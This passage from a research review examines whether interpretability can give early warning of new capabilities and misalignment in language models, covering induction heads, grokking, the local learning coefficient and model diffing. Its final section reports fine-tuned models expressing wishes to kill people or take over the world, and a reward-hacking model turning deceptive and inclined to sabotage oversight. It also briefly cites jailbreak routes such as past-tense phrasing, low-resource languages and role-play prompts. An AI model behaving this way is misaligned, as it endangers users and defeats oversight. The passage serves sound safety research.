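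*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. When a translation model chooses a grammatical gender, it may rely on the person's profession as a stand-in, or it may use gender directly. Both interpretations can be reproducible, but they predict different behaviour on unfamiliar sentences, and only testing those predictions shows which one to use when correcting the model. This is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but it requires investigators to observe new behaviour before they know which explanation to trust, whereas early warning requires them to know this first.

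### Mechanisms that move during training

Developers keep training their models, so an explanation of one checkpoint may be out of date by the next. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The models find the correct answer, "Mary", partly with attention heads that copy the name from earlier in the sentence.

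In the model with 160 million parameters, one head took on this copying role after about four billion tokens and abruptly lost it at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also lost its role towards the end of training, just as a head in another layer became more active in that role. The model's scores on the tasks stayed steady throughout. A monitor attached to the original copying head would have stopped detecting copying at about 30 billion tokens, although the model could still do the task.

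The overall method lasted longer than the individual parts that carried it out. At the end of training, some heads detected the repeated name, others used this information to direct attention away from it, and a final group copied the other name or made the repeated one less likely. For each step, the researchers measured how much of the effect came from the expected heads, at many checkpoints and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and it did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. Larger models also tended to keep the same parts in their circuits for longer.

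Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of detail. A description of the role would remain accurate when different attention heads took it over, but investigators would have to identify the parts of the network performing it again at each checkpoint.

It is unclear how far this stability extends. Tigges and colleagues tested one family of models on four simple tasks that small models can do, and did not examine fine-tuning. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show different trends. Planning an intrusion is much harder than choosing between two names, and many unwanted tendencies first appear during fine-tuning.

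### Known parts in new combinations

Even a reliable and up-to-date explanation of every part might not show what happens when parts act together for the first time. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but Biderman and colleagues cite work in which people got around it by phrasing a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Developers could have understood how a model refuses and how it processes the past tense without anticipating that the past tense would weaken refusal. Testing each part separately would not have revealed the interaction, just as neither input to the product function *f* has any effect alone.

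Testing every combination of features is as impractical as testing every combination of neurons, but there may be ways to narrow the search. Several studies that Biderman and colleagues cite found that models can systematically combine concepts only if those concepts appeared in diverse contexts during training. An investigator could therefore start with concepts that occur in many kinds of text. Li and colleagues suggest that structures tied to particular languages and tasks might show whether a model can perform a given task in a given language. They did not test this, but it would be a good experiment because researchers could write down the predicted combinations before trying any.

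### Testing explanations by prediction

Simulatability tests measure how much explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Participants make predictions first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal (2020) used two versions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, participants study explained examples and then predict the output for unrelated inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict what the model will do when the input changes.

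The study's 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They gave more than 2,100 answers about two models, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted income from personal data. Of the five kinds of explanation tested, only two clearly improved participants' accuracy at predicting a model's output. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Explanations that compared an input with a similar known case raised accuracy on changed inputs by about 10 points, from 63%. The researchers reported 20 such comparisons, so chance alone could have produced about one positive result. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them, so a satisfying explanation may be no use for prediction.

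Language models can also explain their answers in words. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes judging these explanations by their generality and precision. An explanation is general if people can use it to infer what the model would do on other inputs, and precise if those inferences are right. For example, a reader can infer how a loan model would treat other applications if it refuses one "because the income is below the limit", but not if it refuses one "after considering all the circumstances".

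Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answers to 7,000 similar questions, with and without the explanations. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

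Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to about 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that gave the same answer, even if that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

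Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were bad enough that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed that explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course with the men and women swapped, but it swerved. Small models gave more of these misleading explanations than large ones, but among the commercial models, size had no clear relationship to overall gain.

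The benefit also depends on who is predicting and what they have to predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) altered general-knowledge questions, for example by replacing a word or changing "all" to "some". Explanations improved predictions by both people and language models. A weaker language model's accuracy rose by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a stronger one's rose by only about 0.15 because it already predicted fairly well without help. The ranking of the alterations changed too, so a result from one set of questions may not hold for another.

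All of these tests involve short-range predictions. In Mayne and colleagues' main test, the new question differed from the old one in at most two details. They illustrate the limits of explanations with a model that rates a hummingbird as heavier than a pea and gives their weights as two grams and one gram. This explanation isn't enough to predict whether the model will rate a pea as equal in weight to a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the model's estimate for the bill. Predicting a new kind of harmful act from an explanation of a harmless one would require far more information that the explanation leaves out. The tests are still a useful standard, and researchers could apply them to circuits and feature labels as easily as to a model's own explanations.

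### What researchers expect interpretability to deliver

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has set the most ambitious public target. In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", he wrote that the company aims for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, a date still ahead. He envisions something like a brain scan that would check a finished model for flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. The scan would examine an existing model, so it would not require a forecast of what the next model will do. But a tendency to deceive may show only in situations that the scan did not include. Li and colleagues' models with the hidden first-symbol rule are a small example of this.

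In "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" (May 2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that neither interpretability nor outside testing is likely to give high confidence that an advanced model is safe. He still values interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because it might catch some failures that the others miss. He has since moved further from the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. In December 2025, he and his colleagues announced in "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" that they would concentrate on tasks with measurable results. In October 2026, he doubted whether a catalogue of neurons could ever be complete.

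Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the mechanistic programme more broadly. Their May 2025 article "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" argues that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce one to a mechanism simple enough for a person to follow. They point to years of research with few practical results. They prefer to work from the top down, identifying patterns across many activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then controlling those patterns, an approach Hendrycks helped develop. This still requires looking inside the model, so they disagree with mechanistic researchers mainly about the level at which to describe it.

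The evidence on this dispute is mixed. Some attention heads in Pythia changed roles during training, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's suspicion of explanations built from small parts. But the steps those heads carried out lasted through most of training, and researchers found those steps by studying the heads. A high-level pattern for honesty can fail on new inputs, just as a circuit can.

Biderman and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to study only finished models. They say that most mechanistic work explains what a model computes but not why it came to compute it. A company that understands why can apply what it learns to any model produced by the same kind of training, including ones it has not trained yet. They measure progress by three abilities of increasing difficulty. The first is to predict a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it starts. The second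 is to recognise a bad trajectory and correct it during training. The third is to choose the desired properties and design training that reliably produces them.

This position is closest to the aim of early warning, because it puts prediction first and leaves time for correction. Biderman and colleagues add that prediction alone is not understanding, since researchers can fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what produced it. Such a prediction could still be useful as an alarm, but its users would have little idea when it might stop working.

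Successes so far are limited. Biderman and colleagues consider studies of how circuits form during training among the most promising work, and also see a good deal of success in research on memorisation. Memorisation researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they saw later in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods confirmed it. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise, without training the model, remains an open problem.

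## Internal structures that form before a capability appears

If the mechanism for a capability forms in a network before the network can use it, someone who examines the network's checkpoints might be able to predict the capability. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for progress measures, which are numbers that change before an abrupt shift in behaviour, are causally linked to it and vary more smoothly than it does. Ideally, a progress measure would change for thousands of training steps while every test score stayed flat. Researchers have found several internal changes of this kind, mostly in small networks.

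### Induction heads

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones, and they can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) argues that much of it comes from induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's activation, so the activation at C records that B came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head matches the second B to the earlier position whose activation records a preceding B. That position holds C, so the head makes C more likely as the next token. This also works on random sequences the model has never seen, so it does not depend on memorised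 phrases.

To track the ability during training, Olsson and colleagues defined an in-context learning score:

Score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

If the average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, and the extra text has typically made the correct token about 1.5 times as probable. General competence lowers both losses, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect.

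The gain rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. In the larger models, this was only 1% to 2% of the way through training. The change left a visible bump in the average loss. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

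Induction heads formed in the same window. To test whether they caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads would be easier to build. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. A normal model needs two layers for an induction head, because a first head has to pass on what the previous token was. The altered model blends each key with the one before it:

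new key(*j*) = *s* · key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) · key(*j* − 1)

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one layer is enough, and one-layer models, which normally never show the jump, did show it. Deeper models showed it earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as learning to combine layers at all, may have produced both changes.

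The experiment is good evidence that the heads matter, but detecting them would have given little or no warning, since the structure and the behaviour changed together. For the small models, the researchers saved a snapshot about every 50 million tokens and found both changes in the same window. For the large models they had only about 15 snapshots, so they could have missed the heads forming shortly before the behaviour changed.

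Later work on simpler tasks found the same timing. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers had to label an item using two labelled examples in the prompt. They first learned to guess one of the two labels shown, rather than any of the five possible labels, and then jumped to 99.99% accuracy as induction circuits formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model with 19 numbers and finds that three of them, which together make up an induction head, drive the fall in loss. When the researchers trained only those three, learning followed nearly the same course but slightly faster. In tasks like these, each improvement in the mechanism immediately improves the predictions, so detecting the mechanism would give no advance warning.

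### Grokking

A mechanism can form before the capability appears if something hides the mechanism's effect. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on but begins to get new examples right only after much more training. Nanda and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer that added two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113, so the answer to 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the others stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training set, then rose to nearly 100%.

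By examining the parameters and activations, the researchers worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats each number as an angle, much as a clock does with hours. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents the sines and cosines of these angles and combines them:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

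sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For every possible answer *c*, it then computes

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. One frequency can't reliably pick out that answer, because other answers can score almost as high. At *k* = 14, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the results for five frequencies, which in the main experiment were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is eight too high scores only about 1.4. Removing any of these frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

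The researchers calculated the two progress measures by writing the network's outputs as a sum of waves in *a* and *b* and removing some of them. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the waves that represent *a* + *b* at the five frequencies, which shows how well the network would do with the general method alone. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies, kept the rest and measured the loss on the training pairs, which shows how well the network would do mostly from memory.

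| Passes through the training set | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High and flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general method thus began to form about 8,000 passes before performance on new pairs improved. During that time the network gradually shifted from memorised answers to the trigonometric method, but the remaining memorisation spoiled its answers to new pairs. The training used weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks parameters. The general method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network did not grok.

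This is the clearest early signal that anyone has measured, but nobody could have used it at the time, because both measures depend on five frequencies that the researchers learned from the finished network. They also tracked two quantities that can be calculated without knowing those frequencies. The first, how concentrated the parameters are in a few frequencies, rose sharply only when the loss on new pairs was already dropping. The second, the sum of the squared parameters, moved earlier, falling throughout the plateau, but a falling sum does not show what the network is learning.

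Even someone who knew the frequencies could not have predicted when the jump would happen. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general notion of a critical value that would let them predict it. Barez and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that quantitative results from grokking carry over to language models, which train on far more data, make far fewer passes over it and use different amounts of weight decay.

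### Grammar in BERT

Precursors also appear in a language model trained on ordinary text. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tracked BERT as it learned to fill in missing words. A model can better guess "nests" in a phrase about a bird that builds ugly nests if it uses "builds" and "ugly", the words with a direct grammatical link to the missing one. During training, some of BERT's attention heads learn to specialise in such links. The researchers measured how often the heads pointed to the correct grammatical partner in 1,000 newspaper articles. They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one.

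BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The specialised attention appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and the BLiMP scores began to climb later in the drop. The order was the same with three random seeds. The changes were still abrupt on continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

To find out whether the attention structure caused the ability, they trained other models with an extra term in the loss:

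Loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention to grammatical partners)

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, models trained with the penalty scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for normal models, and showed no clear jump in either the structure or the ability. Penalising the attention during training gives stronger evidence than switching off heads in a finished model, because it tests whether the structure matters for learning.

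The structure has several weaknesses as a warning sign, though. Guessing would give 50% on BLiMP, so the penalised models had still learned a fair amount of grammar. They improved through another strategy, which had its own sudden drop in loss at about 6,000 steps. A monitor for grammatical attention would have missed this strategy. Rewarding the structure left the BLiMP score at 74% and made the overall loss much worse. The strength of the structure also did not correlate with ability across normal models with different seeds. The structure may therefore indicate roughly when a model will learn grammar, but not how well.

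The lead was also short. Both changes fell within about 10,000 steps of a run planned for a million, or 1% of it. In a training run of 100 days, that would be one day at most. The researchers locate an abrupt change in a measure *f* at the step *t* that gives the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

This compares the slope just after *t* with the slope just before it. Nobody can calculate it until Δ steps after *t*, or be sure which value is the largest until the run is over. If Δ is 5,000 steps, as in the researchers' example, at least half of the lead would be gone before the first calculation.

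Acting on such a warning might cause trouble too. Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty at different times and got the worst models when they lifted it in the middle of an abrupt change. One experiment with one penalty doesn't settle how developers should respond, but it suggests that changing the training as soon as a warning appears could damage the model.

### Factual recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a longer delay between structure and behaviour. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They then tested the model on sentences about the same people, in wording it had not seen used for them, to separate knowledge from rote memory.

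The model first learned how common each answer was. Its loss then plateaued at the level expected without information about individuals. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, this would be a loss of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, on the first mention of a birthplace. The model began to connect people with their facts only after this plateau.

During the plateau, the model attended increasingly to the person's name when it had to supply a fact. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the plateau ended because this attention pattern had formed. They trained a new model from scratch but forced it to use the attention patterns from a checkpoint of an earlier model. The later in the plateau the checkpoint came, the faster the new model learned, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. Their explanation is that until a path leads from the answer back to the name, the training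 algorithm spreads its corrections over irrelevant words, so the layers that store facts learn slowly.

An observer could still have misread the early signs, because attention to names fell at first. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning than those of an untrained model, because at that stage the model attended to the type of fact and not to the name.

The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data, and it was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. A developer could therefore estimate its length from the data and a few smaller runs, without examining any activations. Examining them can help explain the plateau and perhaps show whether a particular run is on schedule.

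As soon as the model began to recall facts about people in its training data, it also began to give overconfident answers about people who were not in it. The recall circuit therefore formed before these hallucinations too, but an investigator who had correctly identified the circuit would have predicted recall and could easily have missed the hallucinations.

### Abilities that prompts do not yet bring out

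A checkpoint may already have an ability that nobody can bring out by prompting. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They asked the generators for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Early in training, the generators produced pictures closer to one of the groups they had seen. Later, they learned to combine small size and blue colour.

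Park and colleagues plotted how accurately each checkpoint of an image generator reproduced the requested colour and size. The generator's path on this plot turned suddenly partway through training. At about that point, the researchers could make it produce small blue circles by altering its activations. They write that this worked substantially before plain requests did. They conclude that a generator first acquires an ability and then learns to use it when asked, and they suspect that the same is true of other generative models, including language models.

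Altering activations has a practical advantage over the measures from grokking, because an investigator may not need to know how the finished network does the task. The investigator still needs a named ability and a way to recognise success. Fine-tuning weak models, as Snell and colleagues did for their forecasts, also draws out an ability early, but it changes the model's parameters, whereas altering activations leaves them unchanged.

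The main difficulty is deciding when the result counts as the network's own ability. If investigators try enough alterations, one may produce a small blue circle by accident, and a precise enough alteration could supply most of the picture. This experiment had few possible pictures, each 32 pixels wide, and a classifier could recognise the right one. For an ability such as planning an intrusion, success would be harder to define and there would be far more possible alterations.

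Park and colleagues also found that the data affected the order of learning. The generators learned colour sooner when the contrast between red and blue was increased, and size sooner when the difference in size was increased. The paper measures these differences with the "concept signal", the amount by which a picture changes when one property changes. In language, the equivalent would be how much the text changes when the concept does, which is much harder to calculate.

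### The local learning coefficient

Unlike these signals, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be used without knowing which capability to look for. It measures how precisely a network's parameters have to be set to keep the loss near its current value. If learning a new skill makes the network more complicated, the LLC should rise, whatever the skill is.

Consider a network with a single parameter *w*, whose best value is 0. If the loss is *w*², the values of *w* that keep the loss below ε span a width of 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). The LLC is the exponent, so it is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range of good values narrows by a factor of 100 for *w*² but only ten for *w*⁴. A low LLC therefore means that many nearby settings do almost equally well. With many parameters, the range becomes a volume *V*, and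 for very small ε

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1)

where λ is the LLC, *c* is a constant and *m* is a second property of the network's parameters that equals 1 in simple cases.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimate instead:

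λ̂ = *n*β · (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and β is a constant. To find the average, software starts from the checkpoint's parameters and takes many small random steps, biased towards low loss and pulled back towards the start. If the loss rises a lot when the parameters move, the estimate is high. For the loss *w*², the average rise is 1/(2*n*β) when the pull is negligible, which gives the correct value of 1/2.

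Hoogland and colleagues calculated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the LLC briefly stopped changing. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. In the third stage it formed heads that attend to the previous token, and in the fourth it formed induction heads and its in-context learning improved. Training runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions.

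The first half of the induction circuit therefore appeared one stage before in-context learning did. Comparing finished induction heads with the in-context learning score would not reveal this small lead. But heads that attend to the previous token are probably useful for other things too, so only someone who already knew the circuit would have taken them as a sign that in-context learning was coming.

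The theory behind the LLC suggests why the stages occur and what an actual forecast would require. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution is the one with the lowest value of approximately

*n* · loss + λ · log *n*

With few examples, a simple solution with a low λ has the advantage. As *n* grows, the first term dominates, and a more complicated solution with a lower loss replaces the simple one. If the complicated solution lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 100, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. Calculating that number in advance would require the loss and the LLC of a solution that the network hasn't reached yet. Hoogland and colleagues note that the connection between this theory and how developers actually train networks is not yet understood.

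Their own method is also retrospective. They smoothed the whole LLC curve before looking for flat points, then searched for changes in the model that matched the stages. Most, but not all, of the stages matched a change. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict an abrupt change before it happened.

A more recent version applies the measure to one attention head at a time. Barez and colleagues describe work in which heads with similar roles had LLC curves of similar shape, although nobody had specified which roles to look for. The work also revealed a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens with gaps between them. This comes close to what early warning requires, because the method can find structures nobody was looking for and give some indication of what they are. But it takes a lot of computation, and researchers have tried it only on toy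 models.

### Following features across checkpoints and model sizes

Researchers can also look for new concepts as training proceeds, but a network may represent the same concept in different directions at different checkpoints. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint therefore works less well on the next, and a feature can appear to vanish when only its direction has changed. One way to avoid this is to train a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints.

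According to Barez and colleagues, studies using such methods find roughly the same order of development. Features for particular tokens and surface patterns form first, and abstract features, including those shared between languages, form later. A typical feature starts as noisy activity with no clear meaning and gradually comes to represent one concept. Its direction then drifts for a while before stabilising. The order and timing are largely the same across random seeds. This is encouraging because a precursor that appeared at a different time in every run would be no use as a warning.

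A feature's first appearance can still mislead. Drift can make an old feature look new, which would raise a false alarm in a comparison of checkpoints. Some structures also change function. Barez and colleagues cite research in which induction heads later turned into heads that represent the prompt's task, and these came to matter more for learning from examples in the prompt. In some artificial settings, this in-context learning appeared and then disappeared while the training loss was still falling.

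Small models can also provide early warning, since they can go through a change long before developers train a larger one. Olsson and colleagues followed a series of models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, all of which formed induction heads and gained about the same amount of in-context learning. Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of some simple circuits persisted across Pythia models of different sizes. For abilities like these, the small model is a good guide to the large one. But small models lack the capabilities that cause most concern, and there may be nothing related to those capabilities to find in them. Olsson and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

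### How much warning the signals would have given

| Work | Largest network | Structure | Lead over behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Induction heads | None measured |
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Trigonometric addition | About 8,000 passes through the data |
| Chen and colleagues | BERT-Base, about 110 million parameters | Attention to grammatical partners | 10,000 steps at most |
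| Zucchet and colleagues | 44 million parameters | Attention from facts to names | Much of the plateau |
| Hoogland and colleagues | About three million parameters | Heads that attend to the previous token | One stage |

Researchers have measured a lead only in networks that are tiny by current standards, and found none in the only network studied that had billions of parameters. The evidence for early warning therefore comes from networks much smaller than any that could do serious harm. These results don't show that leads shrink as models grow, because the tasks also differed and the large models had few checkpoints.

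A more serious problem is that nearly all demonstrations of this kind are retrospective, as Barez and colleagues find. Researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. They rarely examine runs in which a similar structure formed but no capability followed, so they cannot say how often the signal would have raised a false alarm. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between structure and ability across seeds, which suggests that false alarms could be fairly common.

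Sudden behaviour can also come from parts that change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly became more like induction heads and their contributions added up, while overall performance jumped. For example, ten heads might each add a little to the right answer's score, while a wrong answer stays ahead until their total passes a certain value. The model's answer then changes all at once, even though each head improved steadily. A monitor designed to detect abrupt changes in single heads would miss this. Tracking the slow growth could give a very early warning, but operators would need to know how large the total had to be for the answer to change.

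Barez and colleagues cite evidence that several kinds of attention heads take on their roles during the same short period of training. A general measure such as the local learning coefficient (LLC) might therefore show that the network is reorganising without helping investigators tell a harmless new skill from a dangerous one.

A few results come closer to real prediction. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, in which weight decay favours whichever needs smaller parameters. They used this explanation to predict two effects that nobody had reported. A network that had already grokked would return to memorising if it were trained further on a small enough part of the data, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data would generalise only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions, though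 again only in small networks on artificial tasks with a known solution.

Outside such tasks, memorisation is the behaviour that researchers have tried most explicitly to forecast. In 2023, Stella Biderman and others argued that a forecast of which passages a large model will memorise should above all miss few cases. If it misses one, the developer pays for a full model that leaks the passage, whereas a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. A false alarm about a dangerous capability emerging partway through a large run would cost far more, because the developer would have to stop or change a run already well under way.

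## Warning signs of harmful change during fine-tuning

A false alarm is less disruptive during fine-tuning than during pretraining, because the run is short and the developer still has the original model. Investigators can also compare the new model with the original. Most research on warning signs at this stage concerns emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. It has become the best-studied harmful form of emergent behaviour because researchers can produce it deliberately and know which data caused it.

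### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

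Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same flawed code mostly did not either when the examples presented it as material for a security course, as Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The flawed code alone therefore cannot account for the change. The model seems to respond to what the examples imply about their author's intentions.

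The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the team picked the eight afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer estimate of how the model behaves in general.

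The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They used a strict standard, counting a model only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code did, with both random seeds they tried. Bad advice may be a stronger trigger than bad code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All four gave misaligned answers to the same eight questions, at rates of 17% to 35%.

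*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends partly on the judge and the threshold, and that it can be low even when particular behaviours have changed substantially. Any claim that an internal signal appeared before the behaviour therefore depends on how sensitive the behavioural test was.

### Model diffing and the toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside these models, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. They began by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and calculated for each feature

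change = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

They ranked the features by this change and kept the top 1,000 or so. A large change does not show that a feature affects behaviour, so they tested these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes its answer. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when weakened. Because steering too hard produces nonsense, they allowed no more than 10% of answers to become incoherent. Ten features remained, and the researchers interpreted each one by reading the texts on which it was most active.

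The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in fiction and elsewhere. It also responds to prompts that try to get past a model's safety training by telling it to play a role. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

One suggested explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give it, because doing so makes the training answers more probable, and the model picks up those characters' other habits too. This would also explain the security-course control, since an instructor who shows students flawed code is not malicious.

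The change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one, whether averaged over the 44 questions or over a single question. However, the researchers had ranked the features by how much each one rose in nine of the misaligned models, so good separation on those nine was partly built in. The result shows that the misaligned models have something in common internally, but it is weaker evidence that the feature would identify a new misaligned model.

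### Signals that preceded misaligned answers

The best evidence for early warning comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% contained insecure code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

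Each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the experiment shows that the feature responds to a smaller amount of bad data, not that it responds earlier in a training run. The feature could still alert a developer to a few hundred bad examples in the training data when sampled answers look normal. That warning would be correct about the data even if the model never did anything harmful.

It is less clear that looking inside the model was necessary. The misalignment score counted only answers that crossed a grader's threshold, and Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about all-or-nothing scoring applies here as well. A graded behavioural measure might also have risen at 5%. Nadaf uses one, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to prepared answers:

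margin = average log *p*(misaligned answer) − average log *p*(aligned answer)

A measure based on the model's output probabilities can change long before the model writes a misaligned answer, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. Comparing the toxic persona feature with such a measure would be a fairer test than comparing it with a count of bad answers.

In another case, Wang and colleagues examined a model trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Broader behavioural tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The feature had correctly indicated a problem in a model that the main test had cleared, and a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had selected it to detect. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the confirmation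 of harm came from the behavioural tests.

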